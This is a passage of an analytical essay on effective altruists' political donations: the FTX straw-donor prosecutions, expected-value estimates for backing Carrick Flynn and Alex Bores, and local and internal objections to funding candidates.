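According to the charges against Salame, he and Singh acted as straw donors for Bankman-Fried between the fall of 2021 and the November 2022 election. The money came from Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried controlled, and it moved in four steps:

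1. FTX customers wired dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. They thought they were depositing the money with FTX to trade with.
2. Alameda sent money from its accounts to the personal bank accounts of the executives. It recorded these transfers as "loans" or "expenses", but most of the supposed loans had no written agreement, interest, collateral or sign of repayment.
3. The executives quickly sent the money on to campaigns and political committees. Singh testified that he had signed blank checks, which helped hide the fact that customers' money was paying for the donations.
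4. The campaigns and committees reported the executives to the FEC as the donors.

Bankman-Fried used other people's names partly because he did not want a reputation as a left-leaning partisan or a public connection to Republican candidates. Salame therefore became the Republican donor and Singh the Democratic one. Schwartz reports that a political consultant described Singh's role as being the "center-left face of our spending". The gifts in Singh's name included $1.1 million to an LGBTQ political committee.

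The scheme also got around the limits on hard money. Prosecutors wrote that in dozens of cases Bankman-Fried had already given a candidate the legal maximum. Donating under three names allowed the same source to supply $8,700 for a primary instead of $2,900. Alameda could not legally have given candidates any money, because federal law bars corporations from donating to them.

Super PACs can accept unlimited gifts, including from corporations, so the election-law violation in those donations was reporting a false donor. Bankman-Fried gave Protect Our Future its $23 million under his own name, so those gifts were not straw donations, even if some of the money came from customers.

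Salame and the others made over 300 unlawful contributions totaling tens of millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*).

### Two guilty pleas and a charge that no jury decided

On February 28, 2023, Singh pleaded guilty to six counts, including conspiracy to make unlawful political contributions (Schwartz, 2023, *Another top lieutenant turns on FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried*). He then testified against Bankman-Fried. Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and defraud the FEC, and to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 90 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $6 million in forfeiture and more than $5 million in restitution.

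The Justice Department's first indictment of Bankman-Fried, announced in December 2022, included a charge of violating campaign finance laws. Prosecutors moved to withdraw that charge in July 2023 because it was not part of the agreement under which the Bahamas had extradited him, according to CryptoSlate. In August they told the court they would file a new indictment to make clear that he "remains charged with conducting an illegal campaign finance scheme", Blockworks reports.

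The new indictment had seven counts, covering fraud, conspiracy to commit fraud and conspiracy to launder money, but no campaign-finance count. Prosecutors instead described the donations as part of the fraud, one of the ways Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money and tried to conceal it. They could therefore tell jurors about the donations without asking them to decide whether he had broken election law.

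Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, told the jury that Bankman-Fried had moved customers' funds to Alameda and that some of the money then went to his "political lobbying organization", which spent it on donations to congressional candidates and PACs. The appeals court's opinion, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), summarizes this testimony without naming the organization, so it does not establish that Ellison meant Guarding Against Pandemics.

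The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, not of making illegal campaign donations. The appeals court found that the evidence showed he had used customers' money for political contributions, and two of his executives admitted to conspiring to make illegal ones.

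### Getting the money back

When a company goes bankrupt, its new managers can try to recover money it should not have paid out and use it to repay creditors. Lawyers call this a clawback. Blockworks reports that by August 2023, politicians who had received donations linked to FTX had begun to hand over the money, after the Justice Department made clear that they were not immune to clawbacks.

Some recipients had already decided to give the money to charity. This distanced them from Bankman-Fried but did not help the FTX customers who had lost their deposits.

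Candidates also had no way to return much of the money, because it had never gone to them. Protect Our Future had spent mostly on advertising. Becca Balint, who won Vermont's House seat that November, had little to return. She said she would give a $2,900 contribution from Bankman-Fried to charity, but the LGBTQ committee that received $1.1 million in Singh's name had also supported her, and Protect Our Future had endorsed her.

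### From a suspected donor to a convicted one

Bankman-Fried was still contesting his conviction in late 2026. A judge denied him a new trial in April, and in the second week of June he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On June 12 the appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture.

Bankman-Fried mainly argued that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. Parker, writing for the court, answered with *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which a person who uses an important lie to get someone's money commits fraud even without intending to leave the victim poorer. Parker acknowledged that many of the victims may be repaid in full.

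In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. He asks the justices to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. Neither question concerns his political donations. A new trial or a pardon for him would not by itself undo the guilty pleas of Singh and Salame.

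Effective altruists lost their largest political donor in the collapse, and their best answer to critics of his money became weaker. In Oregon, Flynn's supporters had argued that Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to prevent pandemics. They may have been right, but the trial showed that a donor could believe in a good cause and still fund it with stolen money. After that, vouching for a donor's motives would no longer be enough to reassure a skeptical voter or reporter.

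The trial also gave opponents sworn testimony to quote when attacking other donors from the movement. In 2022, Flynn's rivals could point only to a billionaire in the Bahamas, a large advertising budget and their own guesses about what he wanted. The five people charged all came from Bankman-Fried's companies, and neither Protect Our Future nor Guarding Against Pandemics was a defendant. Later critics still used his name against AI safety advocates.

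The appeal brought the case back into the news during the 2026 campaign. The judges wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and listed political contributions among the things he bought, Courthouse News reported. The ruling came eleven days before New York's primary, in which the source of a candidate's money was again an issue.

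## The donors' case for funding candidates

After FTX collapsed, many effective altruists still accepted the reasoning that had led them to support Flynn. It rests on expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A donation that will probably achieve nothing can still be worth making if success would do enough good.

### The 2022 argument for Flynn

In September 2021 the Biden administration announced a ten-year, $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, NY1 (2021) reported. Congress funded almost none of it. In *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2022) argued that members of Congress did not oppose the plan, but none was desperate to pass it. He argued that Flynn would be, and Flynn had promised to assign a full-time staff member to pandemic preparedness.

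Snyder-Beattie supposed that electing Flynn would create a 1-in-500 chance of eventually passing something as large as the $65 billion plan. That works out to $130 million of expected spending on pandemic preparedness.

Snyder-Beattie then estimated that raising $1 million quickly would spare Flynn 250 hours of calling donors, and that the time saved would raise his chance of winning by at least two percentage points. At that rate, raising his chance by 100 points would cost $50 million. By this reasoning, people should give if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million in donations.

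Snyder-Beattie thought this threshold was easy to meet because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before. But one member controls very little of that spending, so the pandemic plan is a better test. The expected $130 million is well above the threshold. However, Snyder-Beattie conceded that extra government spending has diminishing returns, and claimed only that the 1-in-500 chance was worth more than a certain $10 million, an amount at which the plan alone would not have justified the gift.

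Other supporters counted the damage that the plan might prevent. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022) quotes one who wrote that even a chance below 1 percent had enormous expected value because the plan could save trillions of dollars and millions of lives. If the plan would save $1 trillion, a 1-in-500 chance of passing it is worth $2 billion. Raising Flynn's odds by two points is then worth $40 million, or 40 times the cost. Whether the gift was a good use of money therefore depended on how much good a person expected the plan to do.

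### Neyman's estimate for Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator with a master's degree in computer science, announced a run for Congress on October 20, 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring the developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. It became law in amended form that December. On the day Bores announced his run, Eric Neyman, an effective altruist who was setting up a group to rank political donations, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), the most detailed public estimate of what a donation to such a candidate achieves.

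Bores was running in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was sure to win in November. Neyman therefore looked only at the primary and gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning it. He estimated the cost of raising that chance by one percentage point in four steps:

1. Extra votes only matter if Bores would otherwise narrowly lose. In a rough version of the calculation, the winning margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so there is a 1-in-30 chance that it is under one point. Multiplying by a two-thirds chance that Bores is in the top two and a one-half chance that he is the one behind gives 1 in 90. A more detailed model led Neyman to put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent.
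2. Neyman guessed that a campaign can win one more vote in a typical primary for $100, and tripled this for an expensive race in a rich district. A thousand votes would then cost $300,000 and add 1.6 points to Bores's chance of winning, or about $190,000 per point.
3. Early money also attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Neyman counted money given in 2025 as twice as valuable as later money, and money given on launch day as two and a half times as valuable. This lowered the cost to about $95,000 and $75,000 per point.
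4. A larger Bores campaign might provoke more spending by the AI industry's super PAC. Neyman took off 10 percent of the benefit for this, which brought the final figures to $105,000 for gifts later in 2025 and $85,000 for gifts on launch day.

He thought it about as likely as not that the true launch-day figure lay between $40,000 and $170,000.

The second half of the estimate concerns existential risk, the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Neyman guessed that this risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government generally made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed 10 percent of the government's influence to Congress and supposed that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He then doubled the result, because Bores might do as much good through other routes, such as a cabinet post:

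5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%

That is 1 in 5,000, or two basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Adding one percentage point to Bores's chance of winning would therefore lower existential risk by 0.02 basis points. At $85,000 to $105,000 per percentage point, lowering the risk by one basis point would cost about $4 million to $5 million.

One commenter compared Neyman's estimate with $100 million per basis point, a figure the commenter had seen used as the threshold for a good bet. By that standard, the donation would still be worthwhile even if Neyman were 20 times too optimistic.

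At $85,000 per point, 100 points would cost $8.5 million. Neyman thought that money could instead start about ten people on careers in AI governance, but that having Bores in Congress was probably worth substantially more. He gave less weight to technical research as an alternative, because billionaires already funded the best of it. In a later post, he rated December gifts to Bores about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities.

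### Which input matters most

Neyman multiplied his inputs together, so for most of them, a tenfold error changes the cost of a basis point tenfold. The table starts from the launch-day cost of $4.25 million and changes one input at a time. Two inputs are bonuses that could hardly fall tenfold, so the table shows the cost without each one instead.

| Input | Neyman's figure | Less favorable figure | Cost per basis point |
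|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | $3,000 | $42.5 million |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | 0.16% | $42.5 million |
| Bonus for launch-day money | 2.5 times | No bonus | $10.6 million |
| Benefit lost to extra opposing ads | 10% | 100% | No benefit at any price |
| Effect of wise US decisions on the risk | 5 points | 0.5 points | $42.5 million |
| Congress's share of that effect | 10% | 1% | $42.5 million |
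| Improvement in Congress if Bores wins | 2% | 0.2% | $42.5 million |
| Bonus for influence outside Congress | 2 times | No bonus | $8.5 million |

Tenfold changes in the other direction would lower the price to $425,000 in the five rows that now show $42.5 million.

Only the change to opposing ads makes the donation fail the $100 million test, and that change is unlikely. Neyman assumed that a super PAC dollar does about a quarter as much as an early dollar given to a candidate, so each dollar given to Bores would have to provoke about $4 of additional attack ads to cancel its effect.

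Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the estimate with ranges in place of single numbers. The cost of a vote had by far the largest effect on the result. A quick search of the research turned up a study of elections from 1990 to 2000 that put the cost at $145 per vote, and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. Dickens accepted $300 as a central guess but gave it a wide range, which put the cost per point between $36,000 and $380,000, with only a 50 percent chance that the true figure lay within those limits. If a win is worth two basis points, that is $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point.

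By Neyman's rule of thumb of $100 per vote in a typical race, the $13.2 million that super PACs spent to help Flynn in the Oregon primary would have added about 132,000 votes, yet fewer than 71,000 people voted. The rule was for small additions to a candidate's own budget, so Oregon doesn't refute it, but donors can't assume that it holds for millions of dollars.

The benefit of a win is even more uncertain, and it has the largest effect on the result. Dickens left it out of the model because it is much harder to estimate. Elections produce vote counts, but nobody can observe how much a good decision by Congress lowers the risk of extinction. If Neyman's 5 percent, 10 percent and 2 percent are each three times too high, the price rises 27-fold, to about $115 million, and the donation fails the test.

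Neyman estimated that Bores would have 2 percent of Congress's influence, about ten times an equal share among its 535 members. He reasoned that Bores might be the only member to make AI safety a priority and would know the subject well. A member like that might get $1 billion for AI safety added to a $7 trillion budget, or write the main bill if the political climate changed. But the gain from electing him also depends on who would otherwise win the seat. It would be less than 2 percent if the likely alternative would vote for much the same AI laws.

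### The April 2026 update

Six months later, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman (2026) raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 percent but found that a donation now achieved much less. He expected $3,500 to bring in about five votes, down from 12 in his first estimate, and to raise Bores's chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, a percentage point cost almost $350,000, about four times the launch-day price.

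Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more, so each additional ad made less difference. The last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary had also passed, so new gifts could no longer impress potential endorsers. Neyman therefore advised giving $3,500 instead of $7,000, since Bores could not spend the second half until the general election. The race still looked close, which partly offset these changes.

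If a win is worth two basis points, as Neyman first estimated, the April price comes to about $17 million per basis point. His own figure would have been lower, because he had come to think a win would do more good. He still ranked gifts to Bores above every other available donation for making AI go well. Bores narrowly lost in June.

### Why small donors and early gifts matter

The rich donors who fund most AI safety work cannot cover a candidate's budget, because the law limits them to the same gift as everyone else. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026), a post on the blog Thing of Things, calculates that giving the maximum to every candidate it recommends would cost $64,000, and that Dustin Moskovitz could give them no more than that. A foundation will probably support a promising research group if an ordinary donor doesn't, but only another individual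 can replace that donor's gift to a candidate, and few people choose candidates for their views on AI risk.

*US Citizens* (2022), an essay from the time of Flynn's campaign, made the same argument. It added that the first member of Congress to prioritize such risks would make a bigger difference than any later one, because any single member can introduce a bill.

A dollar given directly to a candidate also buys more than a dollar given to a super PAC. Shu (2021) explains in *There's a role for small EA donors in campaign finance* that broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary, while super PACs often pay three to ten times as much for comparable slots. Candidates can also tailor ads to their own polling and use the money they raise to help their party in other races, which improves their chances of getting a powerful committee seat.

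Unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who might win, and they treat early fundraising as a sign of that. One of Bores's rivals, Erik Bottcher, had announced raising $683,000 on his first day, so Neyman wanted Bores to beat that figure. For similar reasons, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers in *Open Thread 217* (2022) to donate to Flynn before the March 31 reporting deadline.

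Industry spending gave donors another reason to act. In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores its top target, and by April it had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads. Neyman argued that the group mainly wanted to take credit for a defeat that was likely anyway, in order to scare other legislators away from regulating AI, as Fairshake had done with Katie Porter. His contacts in Washington told him it was working. If Bores won, legislators would see that they could regulate AI companies and still win elections. But a loss would make the threat more convincing even if the ads had changed few votes, so donors who treated the race as a test also risked setting back the cause.

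### What Jeff Kaufman learned from Flynn

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early pandemic detection at SecureBio, gave to Flynn in 2022, his first political donation since college. Kaufman (2026), in *Coming Around To Political Donations*, writes that Flynn lost, "and not for lack of funding". His main lesson was to find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters, for instance by checking whether the candidate has already won a local election.

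Bores passed that test as a sitting state legislator. Kaufman read Neyman's analysis, talked to friends, met Bores briefly and donated. By June 2026 he had given to several other candidates and decided to make politics his main form of giving. He was convinced by the argument that most charitable money can never go to candidates. Much of the money he expects Anthropic's employees to give, for example, is in donor-advised funds, which can pay only charities.

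Protect Our Future's results fit Kaufman's lesson, but experience makes a candidate more likely to win with or without the donation, so donors who apply the test strictly may give to people who don't need their money. The expected-value argument favors candidates who can win but might not. Kaufman saw Bores as one of these, with a prediction market putting his chance of winning at 42 percent.

### How much a new member can do

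Most of the benefit in these estimates depends on one new member of Congress having unusual influence. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argues that Flynn would have had very little. In the latest complete Congress, only 14 of the 101 new representatives were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Senators could have blocked the pandemic plan with a filibuster whatever the House did. Flynn would also have arrived too late for most of the negotiations over the 2023 budget, and forecasters expected Republicans to take the House, which they did.

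Snyder-Beattie had already acknowledged that most of Flynn's impact would come years later, so the dispute is about how far to discount the chance of success. If that chance is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, the expected spending falls to $13 million, below Snyder-Beattie's $50 million threshold even before accounting for diminishing returns.

The essay recommends influencing incumbents. Neyman ranked building relationships with them as the next-best political use of money, but thought giving to Bores was two or three times better.

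### Adding backlash to the formula

Neyman allowed for the possibility that donations would provoke more opposing ads, but not for damage to the cause. Including it requires one more term:

Net benefit = (added chance of winning × benefit of a win) − backlash

Backlash here means any increase in existential risk that the donations cause. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* describes how this could happen. Almost all effective altruists live in districts where only a Democrat can win, so a movement that elects its own members would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Recruiting Republicans or working with them would then be harder, and rival candidates would have a reason to attack the movement.

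Neyman's own estimates imply how much backlash would cancel the benefit. At $85,000 per point, giving Bores $1 million on launch day would add almost 12 points to his chance of winning and lower existential risk by about 0.24 basis points. Neyman guesses that the difference between a wise and an unwise Congress is worth 50 basis points, so the donations would do net harm if the backlash made Congress more than about half a percent worse on AI. For comparison, Neyman expected Bores to make it 2 percent better.

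Nobody has measured whether the backlash is above or below that level. The donations could also cause a backlash whether the candidate wins or loses, but they bring the benefit of a win only if they change the result. Neyman expected some unfair coverage of Bores's ties to AI safety and thought it would be "basically fine for him". That is a judgment about Bores's prospects, and the cause could suffer even if Bores did not.

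If the money puts voters off, that effect belongs in a different part of the formula, the added chance of winning, which it would reduce and could make negative. Dickens suspected that the 10 percent allowance for opposing ads was already too low.

### Optimistic supporters

The people who choose the inputs to these estimates usually want the candidate to win. In the comments on Snyder-Beattie's post, supporters put Flynn's chances of winning at 20 to 50 percent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed elections closely, put them at about 5 percent and warned that unknown candidates rarely beat experienced ones with local endorsements. Flynn's defeat doesn't prove the higher estimates wrong, but the wide margin by which he lost is evidence against them.

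Eight days before the primary, *Why helping the Flynn campaign is especially useful right now* (2022) called the race tight and cited a poll with Salinas at 18 percent and Flynn at 14. A commenter later pointed out that in the same poll 26 percent of voters had an unfavorable opinion of Flynn, compared with 7 percent for Salinas. Daniel Eth's *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* (2022) describes another mistake by supporters, some of whom thought the vote would be close because prediction markets gave the two candidates roughly equal odds. Equal odds can also mean that one candidate will win easily but nobody knows which. In a calculation like Neyman's, extra votes are valuable only if the result is close.

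Supporters were also less likely to hear criticism. Habryka, commenting on Snyder-Beattie's post, expected community leaders to punish anyone who spoke badly of Flynn, which would leave readers with mostly favorable evidence. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, had asked people to think twice before posting because local media might use what they wrote, but said he did not mean to discourage disagreement. In a June 2026 comment on Kaufman's essay, Shu revealed that the 2021 post on small donors had been part of a coordinated political strategy to prepare readers for an appeal like Snyder-Beattie's.

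Neyman took more care. He called Bores an underdog, asked readers for arguments against donating and published numbers that Dickens could check. But he wrote that he could say little about the other political donations he had compared with giving to Bores, because most of them were sensitive. Ian Turner, replying to Kaufman, saw this as a general problem with political giving. A donor can check GiveWell's reasoning about malaria nets step by step, but people who evaluate candidates learn much of what matters in private and cannot publish it without helping the other side.

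## Objections from local Democrats and from within effective altruism

Local Democrats who objected to the donations to Flynn argued that a seat in Congress belongs to its district, so people far away should not choose who fills it, however good their cause. Some effective altruists shared the donors' goals but objected to the donations because they thought running candidates would make those goals harder to reach.

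### An Oregon organizer's account

Carol Greenough gave the fullest account of local Democrats' objections, in a comment on the effective altruists' forum five days after the primary. She was a Democratic leader for one of the state House districts that Flynn would have represented, and she co-chaired the county party's campaign committee. She also chaired a local group that had sponsored a candidate forum that Flynn took part in.

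Greenough wrote that Flynn remained an enigma to voters, even though an hour of television often included three ads for him. His website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programs, and people asked her what he had done and with whom. Snyder-Beattie had told effective altruists that Flynn worked through more than 1,000 pages of accounts in India and won a court decision that moved the money, but many voters evidently had not heard this.

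She also thought Flynn's supporters cared too much about one issue. Salinas was in her third term and had a record on women's health care, gun safety, education and the environment. Flynn promised to defend reproductive rights but did not explain how. Two of his rivals had spent years as congressional aides, so she found his claim that he could sway Congress as a newcomer unconvincing.

Greenough was not neutral, since she had supported Salinas. But a commenter who grew up in the district replied to her under Daniel Eth's essay and called her account "100% spot-on". The commenter added that because Flynn had not defined himself, his apparent backing from crypto defined him.

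### Checking her figures

Greenough wrote that FEC records showed fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 from Oregonians to Salinas. Flynn's filings are consistent with the count of fewer than ten. Monahan reported in April that the campaign had named ten Oregon donors, who had given a total of $20,220, or 2.4 percent of the $830,000 it had raised. One of the ten worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and lived in Eugene, outside the district.

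The comparison with Salinas probably overstates the gap. Greenough counted contributions, so someone who gave to Salinas five times would count five times. Her total for Salinas also included many small gifts, while Flynn's campaign did not have to name its small donors in its filings. Still, Flynn would be far behind even with another 100 small donors.

Greenough was surprised that effective altruists had not paid more attention to this sign of weak local support. People who gave in February could not have found it in FEC records, because campaigns do not have to report on the first quarter until April 15, but those deciding whether to give or volunteer in the last month of the campaign could have.

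Greenough's estimate that Flynn's votes cost $1,200 each was slightly high. According to ProPublica, super PACs spent $13.2 million to help him and his own campaign spent another $1.1 million, which comes to $1,097 for each vote in the certified count. But Greenough was writing before officials had finished counting. GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House* (2022) shows Flynn with 12,499 votes on May 27, or $1,146 per vote, and he would have had fewer votes when she made her estimate.

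### Lobbying the winner instead

Greenough counted about 450 contributions to Flynn from outside Oregon. She argued that the money would have done more for pandemic preparedness if the donors had spent it on reaching out to Salinas. Greenough had lobbied and worked on campaigns, mostly at the state level. In her experience, new legislators often cannot achieve what they want until they gain some power, while spending time with committee chairs is effective, especially for a lobbyist who becomes a reliable source of information.

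That fall, Greenough asked Salinas about pandemics and reported that she would welcome advice or lobbying from Flynn and other experts. Salinas was vice chair of the state House health care committee and had worked for Senator Harry Reid and two members of the House. Flynn gave her campaign the maximum of $2,900, though he said he had earned less than $45,000 the year before.

Salinas's answer is weak evidence of what she would do in office, because a candidate in a close race has good reason to welcome experts whose friends might donate. Greenough's own experience also supports lobbying senior members who already control the agenda, rather than Salinas, who would arrive in Congress with as little power as Flynn. Snyder-Beattie's argument for Flynn was that no such senior member wanted the pandemic plan badly enough, and a lobbyist's information might not change that.

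Protect Our Future's attack on Salinas made it harder to approach her afterward. Lukas Finnveden, an effective altruist, checked the sources cited in one of the attack ads and posted the results under Daniel Eth's essay. The source for "Drug Company Lobbyist" described Salinas as a lobbyist for public employee unions and other left-leaning groups. Finnveden also found that Express Scripts, the drug-benefits company, was one of her 11 listed clients in 2014 and gave her campaign $250 in 2018. He called the ad "very misleading", and several other effective altruists said they wanted nothing to do with it.

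But neither they nor Flynn had any say over it. Greenough blamed the PAC for the ads, but she also told the movement's members that they had undermined their own goals in the election. She wrote that the ads made government look corrupt and weakened the Democrat who would face a Republican in November.

### The cost to local candidates

Salinas won, but Flynn's money made winning more expensive. Greenough recalled that Salinas had little money left to answer the attack ads and asked supporters to pay for a cheap ad of her own. Greenough gave more than she had ever given to a campaign. By the fall she had reached her limit for the year, and many others told her they had too. She admitted that their donations were probably too small to make a big difference.

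Most of the money spent in response came from BOLD PAC, the Hispanic Democrats' committee. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, commenting under Daniel Eth's essay, thought Flynn had been unlucky to face an opponent with such an ally. A commenter called _pk replied that BOLD PAC was reacting to Flynn's backers, since it first spent money on April 21, nine days after House Majority PAC's first purchase for Flynn. Both can be right, because the dates suggest a reaction, but BOLD PAC would have had less reason to react without a Hispanic candidate in the race.

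The spending also overshadowed other subjects. OPB (2022), the state's public broadcaster, reported two weeks before the vote that candidates were talking a lot about access to health care, but that spending by political committees had dominated the discussion. Salinas's endorsements from a large union and a conservation group received less attention.

Effective altruists disagreed about how much it should matter to them which candidate Flynn displaced. Matthew Dahlhausen thought donors had given too little weight to Salinas, who supported action on poverty and climate change. Will Bradshaw answered that her platform gave little reason to expect progress on global poverty or animal welfare. Bradshaw judged Salinas by the movement's priorities, while Greenough judged both candidates by what people in the district needed. Because they differed over whose priorities should count, more evidence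 about either candidate would not settle their disagreement.

### Would the same objection apply to any outside donor?

Two years later, different donors also spent heavily on the Democratic primary in the neighboring 3rd District. VanderHart (2024) reported that a month-old super PAC, which had not yet disclosed its donors, had spent more than $1 million in a week attacking Susheela Jayapal, one of three leading candidates. OPB (2024) reported that the pro-Israel group AIPAC had also signaled it was willing to spend heavily against Democrats like her, and cited Flynn's defeat as evidence that such spending has limited effect in the Portland area.

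An objection to all outside money would also apply to money from AIPAC and the AI industry, and to BOLD PAC's support for Salinas. Greenough did not object to BOLD PAC. A Democrat who accepts national money for one candidate needs a reason other than its origin to reject it for another.

Donors can also reply that most demands on Congress come from organized outsiders, including unions, industries and environmental groups. A member of Congress votes on laws for the whole country. A pandemic that starts because Congress did too little would spread beyond Oregon's 6th District, so people elsewhere have a stake in who represents it.

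But many of these organizations have members in the districts where they spend. The Oregon local of the service employees' union could send its own members to knock on doors for Salinas, and they would still be her constituents after the election. Flynn's allies had to hire canvassers. This was the main difference between effective altruists and the other outside donors in the race. It supports Dahlhausen's suggestion that the movement become a constituency legislators want to please, instead of running its own candidates against progressives.

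Effective altruists also invite harsher judgment than a crypto PAC would, because they claim to be unusually careful about doing good. After the May filings showed where Bankman-Fried's money had gone, Greenough called the campaign "neither effective nor altruistic". She had told fellow volunteers that she loved intelligent candidates who look broadly at the issues, but that this becomes dangerous without humility.

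### Pulling the rope sideways

*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, written under a pseudonym, presents the main practical case against running candidates. It borrows the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of politics to a tug-of-war. The two parties pull against each other over a few issues, such as abortion and taxes. One more person on either end hardly moves the rope, because so many people are pulling the other way. Someone who pulls it sideways can move it farther, since few people have a reason to resist.

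Pulling the rope sideways therefore means looking for useful policies on which the parties have not taken sides. Hanson thought there were many, because political debate covers few of the possible changes. He cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that one dimension, roughly left versus right, explains 85 percent of the variation in how members of Congress vote.

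The essay argues that the movement's causes were well suited to this approach in 2022. In a survey it cites, at most 1 percent of Americans named advances in computers and technology as the most important issue. Congress regularly passes useful bills on subjects that get little attention. Effective altruists had money, researchers and no organized enemies, so they could take their proposals to incumbents of both parties.

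A candidate can't focus only on effective altruism's causes, because members of Congress vote on every bill and voters ask about the subjects they already care about. In Oregon, Protect Our Future spent nearly $1 million calling Salinas a drug lobbyist, which had nothing to do with pandemics. The essay pointed out that the movement could lose elections like this one even if nobody opposed its causes.

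Becoming a faction of the Democratic Party would be especially harmful because Democrats can rarely pass controversial bills alone. According to the essay, they controlled the House, the Senate and the White House for only four years between 2000 and 2022, and had enough senators to overcome a filibuster in only one of those years. The author praised Guarding Against Pandemics for trying to avoid this problem by endorsing five Republican incumbents.

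### A forecast of organized opposition

The essay's main prediction was that running for office would create opposition to effective altruism itself, starting with "whoever is running against the EA candidates". In replies to readers, the author wrote that no professional researcher was yet looking for damaging material about the movement and that, as far as the author knew, no ad had ever attacked it. The author thought such ads were likely if the movement kept running candidates, and that attacks could hurt campus recruitment even if few people believed them.

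The Oregon race was some evidence against this. Daniel Eth observed that Flynn's rivals did not attack him for being openly vegan or for having written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Two major articles about the race discussed effective altruism, and Eth thought both were mostly favorable.

The essay's explanation was that crypto was an easier target. A single race can't show whether opponents would have attacked effective altruism if Flynn's largest backer had made his money another way. The later fight over AI was a better test of the forecast.

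One reader thought the essay had underestimated the problem. In safe Democratic seats a candidate's opponents are other Democrats, so backing one would give progressives as well as Republicans a reason to attack the movement. Senator Elizabeth Warren had endorsed Salinas and criticized Flynn's crypto backing. The reader warned that if politicians like her turned against effective altruism, its student groups would struggle at top universities.

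Any cause that spends money on elections makes enemies. Gun owners and unions have had opponents for decades. The forecast of a backlash was more worrying for effective altruists because they had few opponents to begin with, and because an attack on their political spending could also hurt the many other projects associated with effective altruism, such as charities that distribute malaria nets.

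### Replies to the practical case

Some readers of the essay thought it treated two plans as one. They agreed that a movement seeking power as a movement would cause the problems the essay described, but they thought an individual effective altruist could run as an ordinary politician and raise the movement's issues when the chance came. The author replied that Flynn's campaign had been the movement's project and that the national press had covered it that way.

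Another reader doubted that lobbying could replace a seat, because interest groups compete for politicians' attention and politicians mostly consult the groups they already agree with. The reader argued that a member whose vote the party needed could demand money for AI safety in return, as members do for projects in their districts. The author answered that the groups that benefit from those projects almost never elect their own people to get them. The two then argued over whether the groups or the politicians start the process. Both were partly right, since a group can win funding without holding a seat but still needs a member who wants to deliver it.

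The same reader said the movement could stop running candidates if the attacks became a problem. That would protect candidates from the attacks, but opponents would remember any attack that had worked and could use it against the movement's lobbyists and researchers.

The essay's premise that nobody opposed the movement's causes was already doubtful for pandemics. Its author wrote that views of the pandemic response were highly polarized. If so, two sides were already fighting over pandemic policy, and quiet lobbying would have met resistance too.

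The premise no longer holds for AI regulation. Leading the Future formed to oppose strict rules before Bores entered his race. If donors had stayed out of elections, the industry would still have entered them, and legislators who had voted for regulation would have had less help against its ads.

This reply answers only part of the essay's case. The industry would oppose strict regulation whoever supported it, but it could do so without attacking effective altruism. When a candidate takes money from the movement's donors, the industry can talk about the donors instead of the regulation. Some voters who dislike outside money will dislike it whichever side it comes from.

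### The silence about Flynn's weaknesses

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried about what campaigning would do to discussion among effective altruists. In his February 2022 comment on Snyder-Beattie's appeal, he predicted that leaders would punish criticism of Flynn and wrote that the appeal read like marketing. He argued that Flynn's childhood poverty made readers sympathize with him but gave them little evidence of whether he would be good in office. Habryka also doubted the claim that Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives by clearing an obstacle to vaccinations in India.

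Habryka withdrew part of this within a day or so. After talking with Ryan Carey, he said he had overestimated how strongly Carey meant his warning to think twice before posting. He and Snyder-Beattie also looked at documents about the vaccination program and agreed that the documents supported the claim well enough. Readers voted Habryka's comment up, so he at least suffered little for criticizing the campaign in public, though a less prominent member might have expected worse.

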